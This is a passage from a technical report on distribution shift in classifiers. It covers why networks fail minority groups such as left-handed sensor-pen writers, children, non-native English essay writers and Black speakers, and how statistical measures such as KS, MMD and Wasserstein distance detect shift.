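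The same arithmetic helps explain why a large network that fits all its training data may still rely on direction. Among 1,000 letters, 10 per cent of them from left-handers, a classifier that uses direction gets 88 wrong and one that uses shape gets 150 wrong. A network with enough capacity can memorise the letters its main cue gets wrong, and it has fewer to memorise if that cue is direction. Its training error is then zero, but it can still misclassify a new left-hander's letters because it has not memorised them.

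Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to tell blond hair from other colours in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond people were men. When the researchers gave rare groups extra weight in training, making the network wider lowered its average error but raised its error on the worst group from 25.6 per cent to more than 60. Without that weighting, networks of every size did badly on the worst group.

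In simulations, extra capacity did harm only if the majority was large enough and the misleading cue was informative enough compared with the true one. When the groups were equal in size, the largest models did better on the worst-performing group than the small ones. A large network may therefore fail a minority when a misleading cue leaves it few exceptions to memorise.

### Why the easier cue can win

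Minimizing average error explains why a classifier relies on the more accurate of two cues. But neural networks can also rely on an equally accurate or even less accurate cue if it is easier to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies this tendency, called simplicity bias.

Researchers built datasets with two classes and 50 input features, any one of which was enough to identify the class. For one feature, a single cut-off separated the classes. For the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so a classifier needed four cut-offs. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled the values of some features among the examples. Shuffling all 49 complex features made no difference to the network's answers, while shuffling the simple one reduced its performance to chance.

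When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks learned the complex ones perfectly. In another test, the researchers added noise to the simple feature so that it could predict the correct label at most 95 per cent of the time. Each complex feature, now with seven bands, still predicted the label correctly every time, but the networks relied on the noisy feature and scored about 95 per cent.

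Standard image networks also used only the digit when given pictures with a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph of a car or truck in the other, although one of them could reach 95.4 per cent accuracy from the photographs alone. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same bias toward simple features explains failures on ordinary data, where nobody can list the features and rank them by simplicity.

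Simplicity is one of several things that make a cue easy to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature indicates the class (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (its availability). In the paper's artificial data, the true feature was right 90 per cent of the time. A second feature was right only 85 per cent of the time but had 64 times the amplitude, and the network relied on it more than the best possible classifier would. In images, making an object larger was enough to produce the same bias.

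Gradient descent initially learns features with large amplitudes faster. A feature's weight grows in proportion to its amplitude, and the model multiplies the feature by that weight, so at first the feature's effect on the output grows with the square of its amplitude. A feature with 64 times the amplitude of another therefore gains influence about 4,000 times as fast. A linear model, which computes a weighted sum of features, can correct for this later in training by giving the larger feature a smaller weight. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased toward large features, that one nonlinear layer was enough to introduce the bias, and that deeper networks had more of it. The role of nonlinearity is not settled, however, because *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) derives a lasting influence of quickly learned features even in linear neural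 networks.

These findings suggest two ways a pen recogniser could come to depend on right-handers' habits. First, stroke direction is probably a simpler cue than letter shape, because direction can show up in the sign of a few readings, while recovering shape requires adding up accelerations to get speed and then adding up speeds to get position. Second, Klaß and colleagues left the sensor readings on their original scales, so streams with large values may have had more influence early in training, regardless of how well they carry over to other writers. Both suggestions remain untested because the pen studies don't identify which cues their networks used.

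Collecting equal numbers of examples from each group may not remove the problem. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that simplicity bias can harm a group even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

It is also uncertain how far the theory extends. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a common form of gradient descent favours the shortcut in one artificial problem. But it calls some assumptions behind existing remedies "tenuous", including that networks learn misleading features faster than true ones.

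### When the same input has two right answers

Under concept shift, a classifier can fail one group even with unlimited data and capacity. Consider an input x that people in both groups produce. The probability of each class y in the combined data is

P(y | x) = Σ over groups g of P(g | x) P(y | x, g)

where P(g | x) is the probability that someone from group g produced the input. The classifier makes the fewest mistakes by choosing the class with the highest combined probability. Take the strokes that mean a one to some writers and a seven to others, and suppose that nine in ten of the people who write them mean a seven. The best rule answers "seven" every time and is wrong for every writer in the smaller group. Changing the answer to "one" would only transfer the mistakes to the larger group.

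A classifier can avoid this problem if the input contains evidence of the group. P(g | x) is then close to 1 for one group, and the classifier can apply that group's rule. For instance, a recogniser that receives the whole page may find sevens with a bar through the stem, which suggest that a similar character without a bar is a one.

The same applies to the invented example with two cues, which assumed that the classifier must use one cue for everyone. The lean of the pen may reveal the writing hand. A classifier that always identified the hand correctly could use direction for right-handers and shape for left-handers, and with 10 per cent left-handers it would score

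0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 85 = 96.7 per cent

This beats direction alone by 5.5 points, so the rule with the lower average error now serves both groups. The classifier can sometimes get the hand wrong and still beat direction alone, provided it is right more than 68 per cent of the time and its mistakes about the hand are unrelated to how hard a letter is to read. With 90 per cent accuracy on the hand, it reads 79.5 per cent of left-handers' letters correctly, up from 30.

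The networks in the main pen experiments had no opportunity to learn to switch to another cue for left-handers. Without left-handers in the training data, switching does not reduce the training error. With only a few, it reduces the error slightly, and a network may memorise their letters instead. A classifier can therefore fail to learn to use information about the writing hand even when the signal contains it.

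### Equal scores, different rules

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows that classifiers with equal test scores may differ greatly on other data, though developers often treat them as interchangeable. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the training population. An ordinary test gives no reason to prefer one of these classifiers to another.

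For example, in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), networks learn to judge whether a sequence of brackets is valid. A network could learn the rule that brackets must nest properly, or the rule that there must be as many opening brackets as closing ones. The two rules give different answers only for sequences with equal numbers in the wrong order, such as a closing bracket followed by an opening one. On a test made up entirely of these sequences, a network that learned nesting scores 100 per cent and one that learned counting scores 0 per cent, even if the two give the same answer for every other sequence.

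D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary image recognition. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

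If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two copies picked at random would typically differ by about 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 2.7 on pixelated ones. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones. The spread depended on the type of change, and for altered brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

Underspecification also affects simple models of people. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a score that predicts eye pressure from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a developer can swap one for another with almost no effect on the score's accuracy in the population it was built on. All the versions did about equally well on British people who were not in the training data. On people classed as non-British, their accuracy varied far more, and a version's rank among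 British people barely predicted its rank in the other group (the correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

Some failures have a different cause, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural. In these cases, the best classifier for the training population has to use a cue that fails elsewhere. Their example is a skin cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect the doctor's judgement, which may draw on information missing from the photograph, so ignoring them would lower the test score. The two-cue example is also structural, because direction is always more accurate than shape in the training data. If both cues were right for 98 per cent of right-handers and the data contained no left-handers, the choice between them would be underspecified.

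Retraining with several random seeds helps distinguish a structural fault from underspecification. A structural fault should appear in every copy, while underspecification can make some copies much better than others for the same group. The test isn't conclusive, because simplicity bias can lead every copy to the same cue even when another cue would have scored just as well.

One trained network is therefore weak evidence about a method. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows, with simulations for medical imaging, that variation between random seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another. In the 52-class task, the two pen networks did about equally well on right-handers but not on left-handers, and chance in training could account for some of that difference.

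### Does large-scale pretraining help?

Many developers now start with a network that has already learned from a very large general dataset (pretraining), rather than from random weights, and train it further on their own task (fine-tuning). The theorem by Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggests that pretraining can improve the classifier's behaviour outside the support of the fine-tuning data by providing better starting weights, but that the fine-tuning data still determines the rule inside the support.

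They tested this prediction by altering ImageNet in four ways. In two versions, the test photographs either had a tint that was absent from training or were upside down. Pretrained networks did substantially better on these than would be expected of networks trained from scratch with the same ordinary accuracy. The other two versions introduced nothing new. In one, a tint that had indicated the class during training no longer did, and in the other, the classes changed in frequency. Pretraining gave almost no advantage on these two.

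A dataset of celebrity photographs gave a similar result. In it, 24 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men are blond, so a network can learn to use gender as a cue for hair colour. A pretrained network fine-tuned on the full dataset was hardly more robust for the worst-served group than networks trained from scratch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge an earlier argument that pretraining can help a network learn more from the few examples that contradict a misleading cue. This should help only where the fine-tuning data contains such examples.

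For a sensor pen, this suggests that pretraining on recordings from many kinds of writers could help the classifier handle unfamiliar grips and angles. It would do less to stop the classifier from relying on a cue that works for nearly all the right-handers in the fine-tuning data. Both expectations come from work on images and may not hold for pen signals.

Pretraining doesn't remove underspecification either. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, all pretrained on 300 million images. Average accuracy on pixelated photographs rose to 55.5 per cent, and the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points. On photographs with altered contrast, average accuracy rose from 9.1 to 46.2 per cent, but the standard deviation also rose, from 0.8 to 1.9 points, so the random seed still affected how well a copy performed.

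A more recent experiment had the same result in speech recognition. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a pretrained speech model six times on 460 hours of recordings, changing only the seed. They measured the word error rate, which is calculated like the character error rate but counts whole words. On held-out recordings from the same source, the six versions' error rates were within 0.04 points of one another. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, the rates differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the lowest error rate on the original source had the highest on Common Voice.

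The seed also changed the model's error rates for particular groups. In a third collection, the error rate for Black speakers, the highest of any group, varied by 4.68 points between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned on 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed had a smaller effect on the gaps between groups, but still had some. Training for longer on the original 460 hours did not reduce this effect. Their results come from one family of models and from English only, though a version with four times as many parameters in its language component showed the same contrast between familiar and unfamiliar recordings.

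Large pretrained models also learn shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) uses 124 misleading patterns from realistic scenes to test 15 models that answer questions about images. It reports that even the best model frequently relied on such patterns. Fine-tuning on artificial examples made the models less likely to rely on misleading patterns they had not seen before, but it also lowered their overall performance.

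## Have other groups of writers and users been failed in the same way?

Researchers have reported similar failures for schoolchildren, Black Americans and people writing in a second language. One well-documented case dates from 1992. In most of these studies, each group's data was also collected differently, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap in performance comes from the people themselves.

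### The 1992 census test

In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for help finding out whether machines could read handwriting on census forms. In 1992 the two organisations held a test and a conference, which Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992) describe in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*. Entrants received a training disc with more than 300,000 images of single characters, written by 2,100 of the bureau's field workers. The test disc held about 85,000 characters written by 500 high-school students, who had filled in similar forms in class.

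Twenty-six organisations returned results. The best system misread 1.56 per cent of the digits and the worst misread 20.72 per cent. A person who classified the first 10,000 digits misread 1.57 per cent of them. About half of the systems had error rates below 5 per cent for digits, 10 per cent for uppercase letters and 20 per cent for lowercase letters.

These scores don't measure the effect of changing writers, because entrants could train on their own data instead of the official disc. Results from two companies allow a more direct comparison. The German firm AEG trained its system on the official disc, and it misread 3.4 per cent of the students' digits. After the conference, AEG retrained the system on its own collection, and the error rate fell to 2.9 per cent. Kodak entered the same system twice, once trained on the official digits and once with crossed sevens added. Adding the sevens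 cut the error rate from 4.7 to 4.1 per cent.

Crossed sevens were far more common among the students than among the census staff. This is the covariate shift described at the start of the report. Label shift is unlikely to explain the digits, because the form called for the same number of each digit from every writer.

### Did the failure run both ways?

After the conference, NIST tested one classifier within and between the two groups. The classifier reduced each image to a few dozen numbers and compared it with stored examples, giving the closest ones the most weight. The researchers divided about 500 writers from each group into ten blocks and always tested on people whose characters were not among the stored examples. The table gives the error rates in per cent. (The original tables have the heading "Correct %", but their captions and the discussion treat the figures as errors.)

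| Characters | Trained on staff, tested on staff | Trained on staff, tested on students | Trained on students, tested on students | Trained on students, tested on staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.7 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Uppercase | 14.2 | 19.4 | 16.5 | 19.3 |
| Lowercase | 19.6 | 23.5 | 19.2 | 25.9 |

For digits, the classifier trained on staff made four times as many mistakes on students as on other staff, while the one trained on students did about equally well on both groups. For uppercase letters, the two classifiers had nearly the same error rates on the group they weren't trained on, at 19.4 and 19.3 per cent. For lowercase letters, the classifier trained on students did slightly worse on staff than the one trained on staff did on students.

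Wilkinson and colleagues infer that the students' digits cover everything in the staff's digits and more. The table only partly supports this, because the classifier trained on students made twice as many mistakes on staff digits as the one trained on staff. The students' digits were also harder to classify to begin with, so a classifier trained on them appears to lose little accuracy when tested on staff digits. The students' images varied more than the staff's for digits but less for letters, which may be why the imbalance disappeared for letters.

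NIST used different software to cut the characters out of the two sets of forms, so the difference between the sets may not be due only to how teenagers and census workers write. Five hundred forms with 130 digits each should yield 65,000 digits. The older program, used for the staff's forms, extracted 53,449 (82 per cent), while the newer one, used for the students' forms, extracted 58,646 (90 per cent). The older program failed mainly on characters that touched or overlapped. If such characters tend to be hard to read in other ways, the software had removed many of the staff's least legible digits before anyone trained on them.

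The staff were also a selected group, since only 2,100 of the bureau's 3,400 permanent field workers returned the form. Those who did were probably more motivated than those who didn't, and than the students, who had to complete it in class. Wilkinson and colleagues think the students' attitude was closer to that of the public filling in a census form. They say their results do not prove that the difference in writers caused the gap, and that the contrasting results for letters weaken that explanation.

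Whatever the cause, a developer who had tested only on other census staff would have expected a digit error rate of 1.7 per cent and got 6.8 per cent on the students. Reviewing the conference later in *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems*, Wilson, Geist and colleagues (1996) say that the best methods get good results only when the training and test sets are sufficiently similar.

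### How MNIST removed the shift

Christopher Burges, who had helped organise the conference, then worked with Yann LeCun and Corinna Cortes to turn the same digits into MNIST, a dataset that researchers have used to compare classifiers ever since. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the process in *Cold Case*. One aim was to give the training and test sets similar distributions, so Burges and his colleagues put the digits of 250 students in the training set and those of the other 250 in the test set, then filled each set up to 60,000 with digits by census staff. They later cut the test set to 10,000 digits, 5,001 by students and 4,999 by staff.

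MNIST's training and test sets share no writers, but they contain both groups in almost the same proportions, so MNIST still tests a classifier on new people but no longer on a new group. Mixing the groups was sensible for comparing algorithms, because on the original split a method could score best just because its developers happened to have a collection with more crossed sevens.

The drawback is that the overall score now averages an easy half of the test with a hard half. The 4,999 staff digits in the test come from only 48 people, and Yadav and Bottou describe them as so clean that they contribute little to the total error. If they contributed none, a network that misread 0.8 per cent of the test digits would misread 1.6 per cent of the students' digits.

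Users of MNIST couldn't check whether classifiers failed some groups of writers, because the dataset did not record who wrote each digit. Yadav and Bottou recovered that information by matching the images to NIST's originals. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) gives 99.87 per cent as the best reported accuracy on MNIST, but says it is still an open question whether some writers are harder to read than others.

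Wagstaff used the recovered identities to look for a different kind of unequal treatment. She assembled 10,000 US postal codes, each from five digits written by one randomly chosen person, and tested classifiers trained on MNIST on them. Average handwriting was therefore the same in every area and only the digits in the codes differed, so this is a case of label shift. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, misread 7 per cent of codes nationally but 13 per cent of those in Puerto Rico. A convolutional network misread 3 per cent nationally and 8 per cent in its worst area, Los Angeles.

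These regional gaps may be chance. Wagstaff grouped the codes by their first two digits, which gives up to 100 areas with roughly 100 test codes each. Even if every area had the same true error rate, the highest observed rate would typically be about 14 per cent for the first classifier and 8 per cent for the second. Some digits are harder to recognise than others, so error rates can differ between areas, but showing that this affects any particular place would require far more codes per area.

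### Adults and children

The writers in the OnHW-chars recordings were all adults. In *Age-Adaptive Handwriting Reconstruction from an IMU-Based Digital Pen through Shared Representations*, Imbert, Soullard and colleagues (2026) tested how a model trained on one age group performs on another. They fitted a stylus inside a STABILO sensor pen so that a tablet could record the true path of the tip.

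The networks had to redraw that path from the sensor readings instead of naming a letter. The researchers scored them by Fréchet distance, where lower is better. This is the largest gap between two points that move from start to finish, one along the original path and the other along the redrawn one, with their speeds adjusted to keep that gap as small as possible.

| Network and training data | Adults' writing | Children's writing |
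|---|---|---|
| Single network, trained on adults | 0.346 | 0.674 |
| Single network, trained on children | 0.785 | 0.448 |
| Pair of expert networks, trained on adults | 0.336 | 0.674 |
| Pair of expert networks, trained on children | 0.724 | 0.429 |

Each group's model performed badly on the other group's writing. On children's writing, the single network trained on adults had a distance 50 per cent greater than the one trained on children. On adults' writing, the network trained on children had a distance more than twice that of the one trained on adults.

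The second result is harder to interpret, because the networks trained on children had only 1,085 training sequences and those trained on adults had 5,189. The networks trained on children may therefore have done poorly on adults partly because they had less data. A shortage of data can't explain why the networks trained on adults did worse on children, since they had nearly five times as much.

Several differences in the recordings may explain this. Children took almost twice as long per sequence and held the pen off the surface for 36.9 per cent of the time, compared with 31.9 per cent for adults. Adults sped up through a stroke and slowed near the end, while children moved slowly at a nearly constant speed. A child and an adult can therefore draw nearly the same line but produce very different signals, as left- and right-handers can.

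Covariate shift probably accounts for much of this gap. The laws of motion that connect acceleration to the pen's path are the same at any age, so slow, halting signals are mainly inputs that were rare in the adult model's training data. But the readings don't fully determine the path. They leave out the pen's starting speed and give only indirect evidence of how the writer holds it, so a model has to infer the rest from patterns in its training data. If children hold the pen differently, the same readings could correspond to different paths in the two groups, which would be concept shift.

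The comparison has fewer complications than NIST's because both groups used the same equipment, but its test sets are small, with 272 sequences from adults and 156 from children.

### When the text changes as well as the writer

The largest performance gaps in handwriting recognition appear when a recogniser is trained on one collection of documents and tested on another. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2024), in *On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models*, trained eight kinds of network on each of seven collections and tested each on the other six, giving 336 combinations. The collections include modern English and French handwriting, George Washington's papers and a Spanish manuscript from 1545.

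The networks had average character error rates between 5.3 and 9.7 per cent on new pages from the collection they had trained on. On other collections, the averages were between 37.4 and 53.9 per cent, even though the researchers counted only the result from the best training collection for each test. Larger networks did no better than small ones.

New writers account for only part of this. Four of the seven collections have a single writer, so their low error rates come from what is in effect a writer-dependent test, and moving to any other collection changes the writer, the language or period, and the paper together. The English and French collections each have hundreds of writers and still show a large gap. The error rate of the network with the best average on unfamiliar collections rose from 6.6 to 28.6 per cent on the English collection and from 5.6 to 21.3 per cent on the French one.

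To find the cause, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza measured how much the collections differed in their letter sequences and in their appearance. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many measurements, and found that the errors were most strongly linked to differences in the text (a correlation of 0.62). This makes sense because a recogniser that has learned which letters tend to follow one another in English will favour English spellings in a Spanish manuscript. Matching the training language to the test collection also reduced the errors when the researchers trained on artificial lines set in handwriting-style fonts.

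Their evidence on appearance is puzzling because they conclude that visual differences do modest harm but report a correlation of −0.3. Taken at face value, this means that collections that looked less alike had slightly fewer errors. They measured visual difference by training a network to reproduce images from one collection and testing how badly it reproduced images from another. This measure may reflect paper and ink as much as the shapes of letters. The study therefore supports a shift in the labels (different letter sequences) more clearly than a shift in handwriting.

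### Black and white speakers

The best-known example outside handwriting comes from speech recognition. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 19.8 hours of audio and matched the two groups' recordings by the speaker's age and gender.

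All five speech recognition systems did worse on Black speakers, with an average word error rate of 35 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for white speakers. Random variation in training is unlikely to explain this. If each system were equally likely to do worse on either group, all five would do worse on Black speakers only one time in 32.

Koenecke and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because Black and white speakers use different words or grammar, which would make it partly a label shift like the one between document collections. The gap was just as large for identical phrases that members of both groups had said, so the systems must have had trouble with the sound of the speech. In the terms used earlier, the distribution of inputs within each class differed.

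The recordings differed in more than the speakers' race, however. The Black speakers' interviews came from a project in North Carolina, Washington DC and New York State, and the white speakers' came from a separate project in California. Regional accents, microphones and rooms could all have contributed. The companies did not publish their training data, so outsiders could not tell whether it included few Black speakers or none.

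In the 2026 experiment by Ginjala and colleagues, the error rate for Black speakers was again the highest of any group, but it varied with the random seed, so a gap of a few points in a single trained model could be partly luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the 16-point average gap across five separately built systems.

### Essays by people writing in a second language

Some teachers and publishers use software that estimates whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven such detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. People wrote all of the essays, so a detector was wrong whenever it attributed one to AI.

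On average, the detectors flagged 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays, compared with about 5 per cent of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 were flagged by all seven.

Many detectors of that period relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. AI systems tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests an AI author. But people with a smaller vocabulary also tend to choose likely words, so perplexity is a shortcut feature that works well for fluent writers and badly for language learners.

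Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the essays' vocabulary. The share of TOEFL essays flagged fell to about 12 per cent when ChatGPT gave them richer wording, and the share of American essays flagged rose to about 57 per cent when it simplified theirs. Perversely, the TOEFL essays were more likely to pass as human after an AI system had enriched them, but the results are good evidence that word choice caused much of the gap.

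The study is less informative about how large the gap is in general, because it has fewer than 100 essays per group and the groups differ in age and assignment as well as first language. The TOEFL essays also came from a Chinese online forum. If some were model answers, or if the language model behind a detector had been trained on them, their perplexity would be low for reasons unrelated to the writer's English.

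A later study, *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2024), found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. Its detectors were built from essays written for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and combined perplexity with other features of the language. Their accuracy was nearly perfect.

The two results can both be right. When a detector uses only perplexity, the same low value usually indicates AI text among fluent writers but often indicates human text among learners, which is concept shift. A detector with more features may be able to tell a learner's plain English from a chatbot's, which would remove the conflict. The second study also trained and tested on essays for the same exam, so its success is weak evidence of how a general-purpose detector would perform on learners' essays if it had never been trained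 on any.

### Right and left hands in video

Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *SOMA*, tested 37 models that accept both images and text, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.8, on a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about first-person video. Some of the questions were about which hand the camera wearer was using.

The models averaged 78.8 per cent accuracy when the correct answer was the right hand and 44.3 per cent when it was the left. Thirty-five of the 37 models did better on right-hand questions. The five people who took the same test scored 89.8 per cent on right-hand questions and 92.7 per cent on left-hand ones.

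The gap of 34.5 points is close to the one that sensor-pen networks showed for left-handed writers, but it comes from questions about the hand in use at that moment. Right-handed people use their left hands all the time, so the result doesn't show that the models do worse with left-handed people.

A bias toward answering "right" could produce the whole difference, even if a model recognised both hands equally well. Suppose it recognises the hand in 23 per cent of clips, whichever hand it is, and guesses in the rest, choosing "right" 72 per cent of the time and "left" 28 per cent. If we ignore the other answer options, it would score about 78 per cent on right-hand questions and 45 per cent on left-hand ones, almost exactly the observed averages.

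Tashkovska and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They suggest that right-handed actions dominate the models' training data because most people are right-handed, and that the models default to "right" when the video is unclear. That would be label shift, with "right" a more common answer in training than in the test. They did not examine the training data, so this is still a conjecture. Mirroring the videos, which turns every right hand into a left one, would be one way to test it. A model that defaults to "right" would still give that answer too often on the mirrored videos. If the errors instead come from particular scenes or movements, they should occur on the same clips in both versions.

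## How is the difference between two populations measured?

Researchers compare two populations by taking a sample of inputs from each and calculating how much the samples differ. The common measures don't require labels, so a developer can use them as soon as new people start using a product. They can show that the new inputs differ from the training inputs, but not how many of the new inputs the classifier gets wrong.

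These measures compare P(x), the distribution of inputs, in the two populations. If only P(y | x) changes, so that the same inputs are equally common in both but belong to different classes, the measures do not detect the difference.

### Four measures and one small example

Suppose four right-handers and four left-handers each hold a sensor pen still, and we note the reading on its sideways accelerometer axis. These invented readings are in m/s²:

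- Right-handers: 2, 3, 5, 6
- Left-handers: −5, −4, −3, 4

The fourth left-hander leans the pen the same way as the right-handers do.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one feature at a time. For every possible cut-off, it finds the share of each sample at or below the cut-off, and its result is the largest gap between the two shares. Here the largest gap is 0.75, at a cut-off of 0, because three of the four left-handed readings and none of the right-handed readings are at or below 0.

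Chance could easily produce this gap. There are 70 ways to divide the eight readings into two groups of four, and 16 of them give a gap of 0.75 or more. If the writing hand made no difference, a gap this large would turn up 23 per cent of the time.

Each letter from the pen has 832 numerical features, and testing them all at the usual 5 per cent level would give about 42 false alarms even if the two groups were identical. To limit these, the Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.00006 here. Each test then needs stronger evidence, so with 100 independent letters from each group, the gap in any one feature has to reach about 0.32 instead of 0.19.

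Testing features separately can't detect a change in how they combine. For example, two readings might always have the same sign in one population and opposite signs in the other. If each reading is positive half the time in both populations, and its size varies in the same way, a KS test on either reading has no difference to detect.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this by comparing whole inputs. It starts from a kernel, a score for how similar two inputs are:

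k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the inputs and σ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical inputs score 1 and distant ones score nearly 0. For m inputs x from one population and n inputs x′ from the other, the squared MMD is

MMD² = 1/(m(m − 1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − 2/(mn) Σ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out each input's similarity to itself. In words, it is the average similarity within each group, added together, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. A common choice for σ is the median distance between the points, which is 5.5 in the example. The average similarity is then 0.432 among right-handers, 0.358 among left-handers and 0.165 between the two groups, so MMD² is 0.432 + 0.358 − 2 × 0.165 = 0.460. If the groups had the same distribution, it would be 0 on average. To find out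 how often chance gives a value as high as the observed one, researchers shuffle the group labels many times and recalculate.

The MMD depends on σ. If σ is tiny, every pair of different inputs scores about 0, and if it is huge, every pair scores about 1. Either way, the MMD is close to 0, so the groups look alike. MMD also becomes less sensitive when inputs have many features, and it is slow on large samples because it compares every pair.

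The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that the values in one sample must move to turn it into the other. For a single feature and samples of equal size, sorting both samples and pairing their values in order gives this distance. In the example, this pairs 2 with −5, 3 with −4, 5 with −3 and 6 with 4. The moves are 7, 7, 8 and 2, so the distance is 6 m/s². If the three negative readings were −2, −1 and 0, the Wasserstein distance would fall to 3.75 m/s², while the KS gap would still be 0.75.

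For inputs with many features, Ott and colleagues give the general definition:

W_p = ( min over α of ∫ d(x, x′)^p dα(x, x′) )^(1/p)

In this formula, α is a plan for how much probability to move from each input x to each input x′, and d is the distance between them. With p = 1, the result is the average distance moved under the plan that makes this average smallest.

The Wasserstein distance depends on the units because it adds up distances. A sensor stream with large values can dominate the total even if it has little to do with which letter someone wrote. But the plan for moving one population onto the other is useful, because it shows what changed as well as how much. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022) proposes giving people a map that carries each point in the old population to a point in the new one. According to the paper, the standard practice with tables of data is to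 compare only averages. Ott and colleagues use a similar map to convert left-handers' features, a repair discussed later in the report. The map with the smallest total distance isn't necessarily the true one, since it may match a left-hander's "h" to a right-hander's "n" if those two signals happen to be closest.

A domain classifier is a model trained to tell which of two populations an input came from. Developers label the inputs by population, train the model on half of them and measure its error e on the other half. The proxy distance is

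2(1 − 2e)

The proxy distance is 0 if the model only guesses (e = 0.5) and 2 if it is always right. In the example, the rule "left-handed if the reading is below 0" makes one mistake in eight, so e = 0.125 and the proxy distance is 1.5, twice the KS gap. The proxy distance is always twice the KS gap when the two samples are the same size, the domain classifier is the best single cut-off on one feature, and we measure its error on the same data. With more complex models, developers need separate test data because the model can memorise its training inputs.

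The formula also assumes that the two groups are the same size. In the OnHW-chars recordings, a model that always predicted "right-handed" would be wrong on only 6.8 per cent of letters, which would give a proxy distance of 1.73 even though the model had learned nothing. Basing e on balanced accuracy solves this, because the same model would have a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent and a proxy distance of 0.

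The handedness classifiers that Prappo and colleagues tested on Bangla pages were domain classifiers in this sense. Their best method's score corresponds to a proxy distance of 1.10, and the score for outline directions alone corresponds to 0.05. Both distances come from the same pages by the same people, so a low proxy distance may only mean that the classifier was weak or had the wrong features.

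### What counts as a sample

All these tests assume that the inputs are independent draws, but letters written by the same person are not independent. A test that treats the 2,270 left-handed letters as independent will detect almost any difference between the nine people who wrote them and the other 119. It would probably also detect a difference if the nine were right-handers chosen at random. To test for an effect of handedness, researchers should therefore shuffle the labels and divide the data by writer, as Prappo and colleagues did.

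Ott and colleagues offer another kind of evidence that left-handers' pen signals have a different distribution. They took the 3,800 features that their networks computed for each symbol cut from an equation and used a method called t-SNE to plot them in two dimensions. The left-handed and right-handed features form visibly different patterns.

The map suggests that the two groups differ, but it doesn't test whether they do. t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together and can distort larger distances. Ott and colleagues also used separate networks to produce the left-handers' and right-handers' features in the method that the map illustrates. If they did the same for the map, the mismatch between networks described earlier could make the two groups look different even if their handwriting were identical. The drop in accuracy reported earlier is better evidence that the signals differ.

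### How many samples does it take to detect a shift?

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these methods on the MNIST digit images and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They altered the test images in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating, moving and enlarging the images, removing examples of one class, applying adversarial attacks, and combining two changes. For most changes, they varied the share of images affected from 10 to 100 per cent.

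They then gave each method between 10 and 10,000 test images and recorded how often it detected a difference at the 5 per cent level, averaging over five random divisions of the data. Some methods used the raw pixels, while others first reduced each image to a few numbers, such as the 32 outputs of an untrained network or the ten probabilities that the image classifier itself assigns to the ten classes.

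The table gives the percentage of cases in which a method detected the shift.

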